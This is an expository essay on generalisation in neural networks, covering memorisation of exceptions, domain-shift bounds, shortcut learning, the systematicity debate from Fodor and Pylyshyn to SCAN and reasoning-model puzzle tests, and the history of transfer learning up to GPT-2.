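Many exceptions are worth memorising, though much of this work treats memorised noise as harmless but useless. Someone who learns English needs both the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and the fact that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) studied how a network can learn both in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, using a setting simple enough to solve mathematically. Most training cases get their label from a hidden rule, a weighted sum like a perceptron's. The rest are "facts", with labels assigned by coin toss. The learner has to apply the rule to new cases and recall the label of every fact, without being told which training cases are facts.

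A learner that can only compute a weighted sum of the inputs has to compromise, and no setting of its penalty on large weights makes both errors low. A kernel method can do better. It compares a new case with every training case and adds up their influence, which depends on how similar they are. In Farné and colleagues' simplest version, a similarity of *s* has an influence of

*as* + *bs*²

where *a* and *b* are fixed numbers. With 2,500 random measurements per case, two different cases typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in either direction, and its square is only 0.0004. A case has a similarity of 1 with itself. The squared part therefore acts almost only on the stored case, so the learner can use it to correct the answer for one fact while barely disturbing its other answers. The plain part carries the rule.

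If *b* is too large relative to *a*, the learner recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well. If *b* is too small, the learner needs a penalty to learn the rule properly, which makes it forget facts. For one standard method, Farné and colleagues found a balance at which the learner recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as that method can. With 10% facts and about two examples per measurement, its error on the rule is 20.8%, against 20.1% for the best possible learner. But its error falls more slowly as data accumulate. With very large samples, four times as many examples halve its error, but would cut the best possible learner's to a quarter.

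To test whether this holds for real images, Farné and colleagues trained networks on 6,144 images from CIFAR-10. Cats and dogs had their proper labels, and 1,228 automobiles had random ones. After training, they refitted only the last layer, using various penalties. In a four-layer network, the version that did best on new cats and dogs still reproduced every automobile's label. When the earlier layers were random and untrained, the best version failed to reproduce a substantial fraction of those labels.

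The experiment shows that a network can memorise exceptions without damaging a rule, at least when the exceptions and the rule concern such different pictures. It doesn't show how training produces this result, because the mathematics covers only learners whose way of comparing cases is fixed in advance. Farné and colleagues also leave open whether the network's depth was responsible.

### When the source changes

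The sample guarantee fails under a distribution shift because, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains, Hoeffding's inequality no longer connects the training error to the error on the new cases. Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010) proved the best-known replacement. Call the training source *S* and the new source *T*. For any rule *h* in the learner's set,

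error on *T* ≤ error on *S* + ½*D*(*S*, *T*) + λ

The term *D*(*S*, *T*) measures how different the two sources look to the learner. Any two rules in the set disagree at some rate on cases from *S* and at some rate on cases from *T*, and *D* is twice the largest difference between these rates for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, on *S* plus on *T*, of any single rule in the set.

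Suppose a spam filter with a 2% error rate at an office is moved to a university. One pair of rules disagrees on 5% of office messages and 15% of university messages, and no pair has a larger gap, so half of *D* is 10 points. The best rule is wrong on 1% of office messages and 2% of university messages, so λ is 3 points. The filter's error at the university is then at most 2 + 10 + 3 = 15%.

The proof compares the filter with that best single rule. At the university, the filter can be wrong only where the best rule is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most their rate at the office plus half of *D*. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) states this step as a lemma. At the office, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these errors and half of *D* gives the bound.

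The two extra terms correspond to a change in the messages and a change in the right answers. Estimating the first kind of change requires no labels from the university. *Beyond H-Divergence* (2020) describes the usual method, which is to train a second program to tell which source a message came from. If that program can do no better than guess, the sources look alike, and if it is always right, the estimated distance is so large that the bound is useless.

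The second kind of change is harder to detect. Offers of football tickets might be spam at the office and welcome at the university sports club. Even if both places received the same messages, so that *D* was zero, no single rule could be right about the tickets in both. The error would show up in λ, which can't be calculated without correct labels from the university. According to *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), λ is also usually intractable to compute for practical sets of rules. People often assume that λ is tiny and adjust a network until its internal representations of the two sources match. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that this adjustment can itself make λ large, since the network may discard differences it needed to answer correctly.

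The bound is therefore more useful for working out what could go wrong than for predicting an error rate. A large value does not prove that a system will fail, because the bound allows for the worst pair of rules, and the learner may have chosen a rule that the change hardly affects.

### The ImageNet retest

A change of source can also be too slight for anyone to notice. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image-recognition programs. They tested so many programs on the same held-back photographs that some began to suspect the field had tuned its designs to those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

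Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But programs that had done better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, and their lead was usually a little larger. If designers had merely been tuning programs to the old test, that lead should have shrunk or disappeared. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Online workers had judged whether each photograph matched its label, and when the researchers kept only the photographs on which workers agreed most, accuracy was about as high as on the original test.

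The programs are old, and the figures do not describe current ones. The result still matters because two groups following nearly the same instructions produced sources that differed enough to double some programs' error rates. A test score can rank programs correctly without giving the accuracy a user should expect from any of them.

### Shortcuts

Larger drops often occur because a program has learned a rule that works only in the training source, which researchers call shortcut learning. Zech and colleagues (2018) found a clear case when they trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About a third of the training X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% from another. The network could identify which system an X-ray came from almost perfectly, so it could score well partly by recognising the system. It did clearly worse on X-rays from a hospital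 system not used in training.

The usual test, on X-rays set aside at random from the same hospitals, cannot reveal a shortcut like this, because recognising the hospital helps as much with those X-rays as it did in training. The sample guarantee is correct, since the network will do well on further X-rays from the same mixture of hospitals. A preference for simple rules may make the problem worse, because the mark a scanner leaves in the corner of a picture is probably easier to describe than the appearance of an infected lung.

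*BRIDGE-KO*, a paper on predicting from patients' microbes how they will respond to cancer treatment, describes a similar problem with laboratory measurements, where models rely on batch effects, which are differences caused by how a laboratory processed its samples. These are often mixed up with real biological differences and vary between groups of patients, so they are hard to spot in advance. More data from the same laboratory would not help, because it would contain the same batch effects.

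### Transferability in biology

*Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026), a perspective in *PLOS Biology*, argues from existing studies that biologists routinely overlook these problems. One example comes from work published in 2020 on camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. A network trained on more than 3 million pictures from 18 studies across the United States identified about 97% of animals correctly within its training source, but as few as about 36% in other collections from the same region. In another example, programs that tracked the posture of birds in a flock were scored on standard measures of tracking quality, and those with the best scores did not give the most accurate results when people checked the output by hand.

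O'Shea-Wheller and Murray attribute the problem to an assumption that deployment conditions will vary in the same ways as the test data. Distance, angle, background and the other species present can combine in so many ways that no collection of pictures will include them all, though a program might still handle new combinations of familiar parts. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*, Murray also describes systems that do not work well but seem very confident in their conclusions.

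The paper goes too far when it suggests that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained uses. The 36% is the network's worst result among several collections. The ImageNet retest also shows that scores can reliably indicate which program is better even when they poorly predict how well it will do. No test covers every circumstance, but testing on pictures from ten forests that supplied no training data gives much better evidence about an eleventh forest than testing on a random split of pictures from one forest.

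They recommend that users test a program on their own labelled data before relying on it, and the sample guarantee supports this advice. Someone who does this is checking one finished program, so *H* is 1. With 1,000 independent pictures from the new forest, the measured error will be within about 4 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. Fifty shots of the same deer are not independent, so the guarantee does not cover them. The result also holds only while the kinds of picture taken in the forest stay the same, so a test in July may not predict the error after the first snow.

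## Combining known parts in new ways

Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of familiar parts, such as a known animal against a known background when no training picture showed the two together. People do this constantly with language. Someone who learns that "to dax" means to hop on one foot can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice and then clap". Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks can do the same, and the argument was originally about the human mind.

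### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

When interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s, some psychologists proposed them as models of human thought, an approach known as connectionism. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn argued that such networks could not explain a basic feature of thinking. They started from the difference between knowing a language and memorising a phrase book. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers do not have such gaps, a property Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity.

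1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts contain the same parts in different places, as the two sentences do, and that each part means the same in both.
3. A connectionist network does not build its representations out of parts. One unit may stand for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John", and nothing ensures that a network with the first unit also has the second.
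4. So connectionism does not explain why thought is systematic.
5. Someone could wire a network to operate on structured symbols. But the network would then be only the machinery that runs a symbolic system, as circuits run a computer program, and the symbolic system would be the real theory of the mind.

*Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for connectionists. If they cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a symbolic system out of units, they have not offered an alternative to the symbolic theory. Building one systematic network would not resolve the dilemma. Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that a network could infer "P" both from "P and Q" and from "P and Q and R". They objected that another network could just as easily make one inference without the other, which people never do.

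### The connectionist replies

One reply was that networks can represent structure. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed to many attempts to build structured representations in networks, and concluded that whether they can represent structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

Paul Smolensky's method shows how a network can combine known parts without a separate unit for each one. Suppose the pattern for John is (1, 2) and the pattern for the girl is (3, 1). The role of lover is (1, 1), and the role of loved one is (1, −1). The network multiplies each number for a person by each number for that person's role, then adds the results for the two people. "John loves the girl" becomes (4, −2, 3, 1), and "the girl loves John" becomes (4, 2, 3, −1). To find the lover, the network averages the first two numbers and then the last two.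 It gets (1, 2), the pattern for John, from "John loves the girl" and (3, 1), the pattern for the girl, from "the girl loves John". Both thoughts use the same patterns, although none of the four numbers stands for John.

*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's work among several models offered as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and finds it generally unclear whether they succeeded. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that a designer who builds in roles and people to fill them has built a symbolic system.

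But a symbolic system does not guarantee systematicity either. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain the two sentences about John by a rule that a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase make a sentence. The rule covers both only because "John" and "the girl" belong to the same category. A programmer could instead write rules with separate categories for phrases before and after the verb, and put "John" only in the first. The symbolic theory therefore also needs an explanation of why people have the general rule, and learning might provide it in either kind of system.

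Calling a network a "mere implementation" of symbolic rules matters for psychology, but much less for what machines can do, because such a network would still handle new combinations. For machines, the important question is whether ordinary training produces a network that can handle them.

### Marcus's copying network

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, tested this with a simple task in which a network had to copy a ten-digit binary number. The network had ten input units, one for each digit, ten hidden units and ten output units. When Marcus trained it on all 1,024 possible numbers, it learned to copy them. He then trained a network only on the even numbers, which in binary all end in 0, and tested it on odd ones. Given ten 1s, it produced nine 1s and a 0. Changing the number of hidden units, the number of layers, the speed of learning or the order of the examples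 did not help.

Copying every digit fits all the even numbers, and so does copying the first nine digits and then writing 0. Marcus accepted that the network's answer was reasonable, since the last digit had never been 1. But the adults he tested on a shorter version consistently copied every digit, so their inductive bias differed from the network's.

The training method, back-propagation, explains the result. After each example, it changes the weight on the connection from one unit to another by

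learning rate × error signal of the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

For an output unit, the error signal is (target − output) × output × (1 − output). Suppose the last output unit gives 0.5 when the right answer is 0. Its error signal is −0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or −0.125. If the learning rate is 0.4 and a hidden unit has an activity of 0.8, the weight from that hidden unit to the output unit falls by 0.04. The target for this output unit is 0 in every training example, so training keeps pushing its output towards 0.

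The last input unit is always 0 during training. The formula for updating a weight multiplies by the activity of the sending unit, so the weights leading out of this input keep their random starting values. When the network receives a number ending in 1, the new digit passes through these untrained connections to an output unit that has learned to stay off. The other nine output units have learned to copy their inputs, but the weights leading into each output unit depend only on that unit's own errors, so training those nine does not train the tenth to copy.

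Marcus also checked whether more experience would help. He first trained the network to copy all the numbers, both odd and even, and then trained it to reverse the order of the digits in even numbers. It still could not reverse odd numbers, although it had already learned to copy a final 1.

### What critics said of the test

In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, published the same year, Elman replied that Marcus's claim that networks cannot generalise "outside the training space" is ambiguous. It might mean that they cannot use a familiar word in a new position, which would be serious. Marcus meant that they cannot handle an input feature that was never active in training, which Elman thought was neither surprising nor a fault. He compared it to an experiment in which cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes failed to develop the neurons that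 respond to them.

The comparison is only partly fair. The people who copied the final 1 had seen many 1s before, and could see that the symbol in the last column was the same as in the others. Marcus's network had a separate unit for each column and nothing to show that the units recorded the same kind of thing. The failure therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the numbers. Marcus (2003) later made a similar point in *Relations between Variables*. If a single unit represents the whole number by its level of activity, a connection with a weight of 1 copies any number, familiar or not. But such a network can learn only simple relations like this one, and could not learn a list of telephone numbers. Marcus also regards it as implementing a rule, which raises the dilemma about implementation again.

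To test the more serious meaning, Elman trained a network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. He found a set of 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was often the subject of a verb but never the object. After 5,000 training steps, the network still gave "boy" a low score as the next word after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 steps, it treated "boy" as a likely next word. "Boy" had appeared as the subject of the same verbs as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", so the network had come to represent it in a similar way and to predict it where those words could appear.

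This kind of generalisation can be fragile. In one of Marcus's simulations, a network had learned that John and Bill love both Mary and Susan. Given "John blickets", which contains a new verb, it predicted "Mary" and "Susan" about equally. Marcus then trained it further on "John blickets Susan", and its prediction of "Mary" fell, because back-propagation reduced that prediction each time "Susan" appeared. A person who hears that John blickets Susan does not conclude that "John blickets Mary" is bad English.

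But Elman pointed out that some combinations are missing because the language does not allow them. English speakers say "the ice melted" and "she melted the ice", but they say "the ice disappeared" and not "she disappeared the ice". A learner that recombined words freely would wrongly accept the last sentence. In Elman's account, a network is more likely to accept an unseen combination when the word is rare than when it is common enough for the absence to be evidence against the combination.

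### The SCAN experiments

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018), Lake and Baroni tested the more powerful networks then used for machine translation. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and paired each command with the correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turn left and jump. "Jump around right" means turn right and jump, four times over. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat an action, while "and" and "after" join two of them.

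They tried 180 network designs and trained each one several times. The table gives the average score of the best design on each test.

| Test commands | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that require 24 to 48 actions, after training on those that require up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Longer commands with "turn left", after training on that command only by itself | 90.3% |
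| Longer commands with "jump", after training on that command only by itself | 1.2% |

The networks did not need much data to do very well on the random test. The best all-round design got about 93% right after training on 4% of the commands. But many parts of the test commands had appeared in training, so a network could answer "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" by joining two phrases it had already seen in other commands.

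"Turn left" and "jump" gave different results because the left-turn action appeared in many training sequences, including those for "walk left", even though the words "turn left" appeared only alone. The jumping action appeared only by itself. Lake and Baroni found that the network's internal representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", while that of "jump" was not close to that of any other command, so the network had no basis for treating "jump" as the same kind of word.

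The network did well with "turn left", but its errors were odd. In a typical run it made 45, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". A person who made that mistake would not seem to have understood the words.

One objection is that the "jump" test gives the learner too little to go on, since nothing in the training data shows that "jump" is used like "walk". Lake and Baroni considered this and added a few longer commands with "jump" to the training set. With 8 of them, the network got 38.3% of the others right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network did generalise, but its accuracy rose gradually as examples were added, whereas somebody who had worked out the rule would need at most one example. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) went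 further and argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

Loula, Baroni and Lake answered part of this in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) with tests that used only words the network had already seen in combinations. For example, the network might have seen "jump", "around" and "right" in other commands, and have to interpret "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), they found considerably more evidence of generalisation but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. The 2019 paper also describes a test of convolutional networks, which process a sequence with the same small filters at every position. These did better on SCAN than the first study's recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, but the convolutional networks' mistakes followed no consistent rule.

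Changing the network's design helped more. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that handles the meanings of words separately from the way they combine, and reports much better results on "jump" than earlier recurrent networks. This supports Minsky and Papert's view that fast learning requires prior structure, but it doesn't show whether a network without that structure could learn the same ability.

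### Practice at combining words

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported that a standard neural network could learn to combine known parts in new ways. They trained it on a long series of small invented languages instead of one. In each language, the network saw a few instructions with the correct outputs and then had to respond to a new instruction. The words changed meaning from one language to the next, so the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to work them out from the examples and combine them.

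Lake and Baroni compared seven models with people on tasks of this kind. Only the network with the new training was both systematic and flexible. Symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid to match people, who sometimes make characteristic mistakes, and ordinary networks were flexible but not systematic. According to a press release by James Devitt of New York University, the newly trained network did as well as the human participants, and sometimes better, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 did worse than both. Those two models are now old, so the comparison does not show how current language models would do.

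The result refutes the claim that a standard neural network cannot be systematic. Lake and Baroni also present it as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but that is harder to accept in full. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that nothing in a network *ensures* systematicity, and the same type of network still lacked it after ordinary training and gained it from the practice. A connectionist can reply that people may get it from practice too, since children hear new words in new sentences for years. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it, because children do not learn from a rapid series of new languages, each designed to reward combination.

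The test also closely resembled the training, since the network met new words and combinations only in the format Lake and Baroni had trained it on. It still failed on the SCAN test that requires longer sequences than any in training. Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect someone who understood "twice" and "and" to handle the longer sequences, apart from limits of memory and attention. The experiment also did not settle whether the trained network carries out symbolic rules internally. If it does, Fodor and Pylyshyn could still call it an implementation of a symbolic system.

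### Long puzzles and language models

The question of longer sequences returned with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested several of these models on puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. The researchers distrusted mathematics competitions as a test, partly because models did worse on a 2025 competition than on the 2024 one while people did better, so the models might have seen the older problems in training.

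They used four puzzles.

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. It takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In checker jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line have to change sides using one empty space. It takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In river crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
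- In blocks world, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, let it produce up to 64,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), and checked every move with a simulator. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its written working, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a related model that does not reason at length. The models without long working did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less working, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving a model an explicit procedure for solving the puzzle did not help.

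Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed generalisable problem-solving for planning tasks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied that the results do not show a fundamental limit on reasoning. It argued that the test did not separate reasoning from the ability to type out a long answer, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

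The first two points are correct, but they explain only some of the results. If writing down a move takes ten tokens, a Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks needs 8,191 moves and about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. But ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, and checker jumping with ten checkers on each side needs only 120 moves. A boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across the river under the rules, so failing to solve such a puzzle is not an error by the model. The other three puzzles always have a solution. Neither point explains why the models failed at checker jumping.

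A small error rate on each move might explain the collapse in accuracy. Suppose a model uses the right procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and makes each move correctly 99% of the time. It will solve five disks, which take 31 moves, in about 73% of attempts and seven disks in about 28%. With ten disks, it will succeed about 3 times in 100,000. Accuracy would seem to collapse even though the model used the same procedure throughout. This would also explain why giving the models the procedure did not help. It does not explain why they wrote out less reasoning for larger puzzles. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* suggests that the models have some awareness of their own limits, which is more plausible for a puzzle with thousands of moves than for one with a hundred.

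Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar allowance for people. Hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", but they blamed limited memory and attention, and noted that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. Anyone who accepts this explanation for people should consider it for machines too. But a reasoning model can already write out its working, and a careful person with enough paper could finish the ten-disk puzzle. Whether or not the explanation holds, a system that has learned a rule but cannot apply it a thousand times in a row is unreliable for most practical purposes, unless it can use a program to do the repetition.

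*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that prints the moves. This would separate knowing the method from carrying it out, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could reproduce a solution from its training data. Short puzzles with newly invented rules would better test whether a model can combine familiar steps in a new way. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested date from early 2025 or before, and several generations have followed, so the sizes at which they failed are weak evidence of where a current model would fail.

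## Using what was learned on one task for another

Puzzles with new rules test whether a model can recombine steps it already knows. Engineers have usually asked a more practical question, which is whether they can use a network trained for one task to train a network for another task faster or with fewer examples. In the 1970s, this sometimes saved a few training steps. By 2020, a single language model could do dozens of tasks without being trained separately for any of them, and researchers began to argue about whether this counted as transfer.

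### Faster and slower learning

In 1976, Bozinovski and Fulgosi published what may be the first paper on transfer in neural networks. *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976* (Bozinovski, 2020) describes it and the experiments that followed. The network, which was much like a perceptron, classified letters drawn on a grid of 7 by 5 points. It kept a set of weights for each class and chose the class with the highest score. When it was wrong, the teacher gave it a lesson, which added the picture to the weights of the right class.

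A network with no previous training needed 12 lessons to learn E, F and T, but only 3 if it had already learned A, B and T. Transfer could also be negative. A new network learned A and B in 2 lessons, while one that had first learned E and F needed 8.

An example with invented numbers shows how old weights can do this. Suppose A and B each cover 16 points of the grid and share 12 of them. A lesson on A raises the score of A's class by 16 when the network sees an A and by 12 when it sees a B. In a new network, one lesson on each letter puts the right class ahead by 4 for both, so training ends. Now suppose the weights left over from E and F put the wrong class ahead by 14 for each letter. Each pair of lessons still gains the right class only 4, so the network needs four pairs, or 8 lessons, to put it ahead.

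In a larger experiment, the network needed 135 lessons to learn the 26 letters of a card punch from scratch, but only 48 after learning those of a video terminal. Much of the reduction came from pictures the network had already learned, because at least 16 of the letters were identical on the two machines.

The simplest way to reuse a back-propagation network is to start training on the new task from its final weights instead of random ones. In *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, Pratt found that networks started this way often ended up less accurate than those started from random weights. Each hidden unit in her networks drew a boundary through the data, and some boundaries that were useless for the new task hardly moved during training.

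The factor output × (1 − output) in the back-propagation formula explains why. For a unit with an output of 0.5, the factor is 0.25. Large weights often push a unit's output close to 0 or 1, and at 0.99 the factor is about 0.01, so the unit learns 25 times more slowly. To fix this, Pratt measured how well each old boundary separated the new examples, then shrank the weights of the useless ones. In a small demonstration, the copied network needed about 3,100 passes through the data, a random start about 600 and her method 390. She also tried seven larger tasks, such as diagnosing heart disease in Swiss patients after training on Hungarian ones. Her method learned faster than a random start on six of them, but the final accuracy was the same.

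### Learning a shoe from one picture

If transfer only saves computing time, it matters less as computers get cheaper. In *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, Thrun tested whether transfer could also make a learner more accurate when examples are scarce. Each method had to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses in colour photographs after seeing one picture of each. Some methods also received 100 pictures of each of five other objects: a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a drinks can and a book.

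None of those pictures showed a shoe or sunglasses, so they could not serve as ordinary training examples. Thrun instead used them to train a network to judge whether two pictures showed the same object, whatever it was. To do this well, the network had to ignore differences in position, size and lighting, which matter little for identifying either a hammer or a shoe. The learner could then use the network to compare each new picture with its one picture of the shoe.

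When the learner has several pictures of the shoe, it multiplies the odds from each comparison. If the network gives a probability of 0.8 that a new picture matches the first shoe picture and 0.6 that it matches the second, the odds are 4 and 1.5. Their product is 6, so the probability that the new picture shows the shoe is 6/7, or about 86%.

| Method | Uses the other objects | Accuracy with one picture of each | Accuracy with 20 training examples |
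|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary back-propagation | No | 59.7% | 88.4% |
| Weighted average of stored examples | No | 60.4% | 70.5% |
| The same average, with learned features | Yes | 74.4% | 81.7% |
| Learned comparison | Yes | 75.2% | 87.3% |
| Back-propagation guided by the comparison | Yes | 74.8% | 90.8% |

With one picture of each object, transfer raised accuracy from about 10 points above the 50% expected from guessing to about 25 points above it. With 20 examples, ordinary back-propagation had caught up with the learned comparison, and the best transfer method was only 2.4 points ahead. The experiment used only one pair of target objects, and every object in the collection had a distinct colour or size, so it is weak evidence about harder problems. Unlike Pratt's, however, it showed a gain in accuracy and not just in speed.

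### Features shared between tasks

Thrun also tried training one network on all the objects at once, and got only 62.1% with one picture each of the shoe and sunglasses. Caruana got much better results from this approach in *Multitask Learning* (1997). His networks had one output for each task, and all the outputs shared a layer of hidden units. In a simulated driving problem, he trained a network to steer and to predict eight other things, such as the position of the road's edges and the number of lanes. Its steering error was 16% lower than that of the best network trained only to steer, although both were trained on the same roads.

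The extra tasks help because back-propagation adds up the corrections from every output when it adjusts a hidden unit. Suppose steering depends on where the left edge of the road is. The steering signal contains little direct information about the edge, so a network trained only to steer may be slow to learn to detect it. Adding an output for the edge's position trains a hidden unit to detect the edge, and the steering output can then use that unit. Caruana calls this eavesdropping. Two tasks can also improve a feature they both need if their training answers contain independent errors, because the errors partly cancel, much as they would with more data.

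Extra outputs might also help for reasons unrelated to what the extra tasks teach, such as adding noise that prevents overfitting. Caruana tested this by shuffling the answers to the extra tasks among the training cases. The number of outputs and the set of answers stayed the same, but the answers no longer matched the pictures. The benefit disappeared, which is good evidence that it had come from information about the road.

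In a medical example, a network learned to predict 35 laboratory results for patients with pneumonia as extra tasks during training. It could not use the results as inputs because doctors would not have them when deciding whether to admit a patient. Of the half of patients that the network ranked as safest, 3.64% died, compared with 3.86% for a network trained without the extra tasks.

Sharing features can also cause negative transfer. If one task needs a hidden unit to respond to the road's edge and another needs the same unit to respond to its brightness, the summed corrections can leave the unit poor at both. Adding hidden units reduces the conflict, and Caruana usually had to enlarge the shared layer as he added tasks. Even then, a robot that learned to predict its sensor readings at four distances became 11% more accurate at 8 metres but seemed slightly less accurate at 1 metre.

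Caruana doubted that any theory would ever reliably predict which tasks help each other, and advised testing each case. Thorndike and Woodworth's explanation, that tasks help each other when they share identical elements, did not reliably predict which tasks would do so either.

### Which layers of a network transfer

In a network with many layers, researchers can measure which layers hold features that are useful for more than one task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet at random into two groups of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied, for example, the first three layers of the first network, kept them fixed, and trained new upper layers to recognise the second group. If the result was as accurate as a network trained entirely on the second group, the copied layers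 were general enough for both tasks.

The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. They detect edges at various angles and patches of colour, which are useful for recognising almost anything in a photograph. Accuracy fell a little when the researchers also copied the third layer, and fell further when they added the fourth to seventh.

Part of that fall came from splitting the network rather than from changing the task. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied a network's lower layers and retrained the upper ones on the same task. Accuracy still dropped if they cut the network in the middle, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in a way that the new upper layers could not relearn alone. This accounted for most of the loss at the third to fifth layers, while most of the loss at the sixth and seventh came from features too specific to the old classes.

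To make the two tasks less similar, Yosinski and colleagues then split the classes into 551 of man-made things and 449 of natural things. They had to sort some classes by hand, and counted pizza as man-made and strawberries as natural. With seven layers copied, accuracy was 25 percentage points below that of a network trained on the target classes, compared with 8 points for the random split. Copying layers from the less similar task still worked far better than using random weights, which reduced accuracy almost to chance when used in three or more layers.

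All these figures are for frozen layers. When the researchers let the copied layers keep learning, the networks were on average 1.6 points more accurate than networks trained only on the target classes, even though the target group had about 645,000 pictures. Retraining a network for just as long on its own classes did not produce this gain, so the gain came from training on the other classes. This contradicts the idea, which Thrun's results might suggest, that transfer is useful only when data are scarce.

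The study used only one deliberately dissimilar split to measure distance between tasks, and both halves were ordinary photographs from the same collection. X-rays or satellite images might differ more from either half than the halves differ from each other. Still, the result explains why pretraining and fine-tuning became common for images, since the lower layers learn features that a network would otherwise have to relearn for almost every new task.

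### One method and three separate players

AlphaZero learns each game from scratch, although its success at several games can look like an impressive case of transfer. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published the full account in 2018. The program starts with the rules of a game and a network with random weights, then plays against itself. At each turn, a search guided by the network tries out continuations. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the winner of the game, which improves the next search. With nearly the same settings, the method beat the strongest existing programs at chess, Go, and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

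But the researchers carried over only their design from one game to the next. They trained a new network for each game, for about 9 hours in chess, 12 hours in shogi and 13 days in Go, on thousands of specialised processors. Nothing the chess network had learned went into the Go network. The chess network could not have accepted a Go position as input, because it takes an 8-by-8 board and Go is played on a 19-by-19 board. The two networks also have different outputs, with the chess network choosing among 4,672 coded moves and the Go network among 362.

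AlphaZero is strong evidence that a single general method can work for two-player games with known rules and a definite winner, but it doesn't show that what is learned on one task can be used for another. Some people nevertheless drew conclusions from it about how soon general AI would arrive.

### Tasks learned from web text

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, was a single system that did several tasks. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it only to predict the next piece of text, on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then tested it on tasks without further training. On questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the right answers, equalling or beating three of four earlier systems trained on more than 127,000 examples of the task. It correctly supplied the last word of a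 long passage 53% of the time, compared with 19% for earlier language models.

Radford and colleagues attributed this to the demonstrations of tasks found in ordinary text. One page in the collection quotes a man who dislikes the word "perfume" and says that it is somewhat better in French, "parfum". A model that predicts "parfum" there has translated a word. A system for one task learns the probability of an output given an input, and a system for many tasks also conditions on a description of the task. Text can contain the input, the output and the description, so a model that predicted text perfectly would also have learned every task that the text demonstrates.

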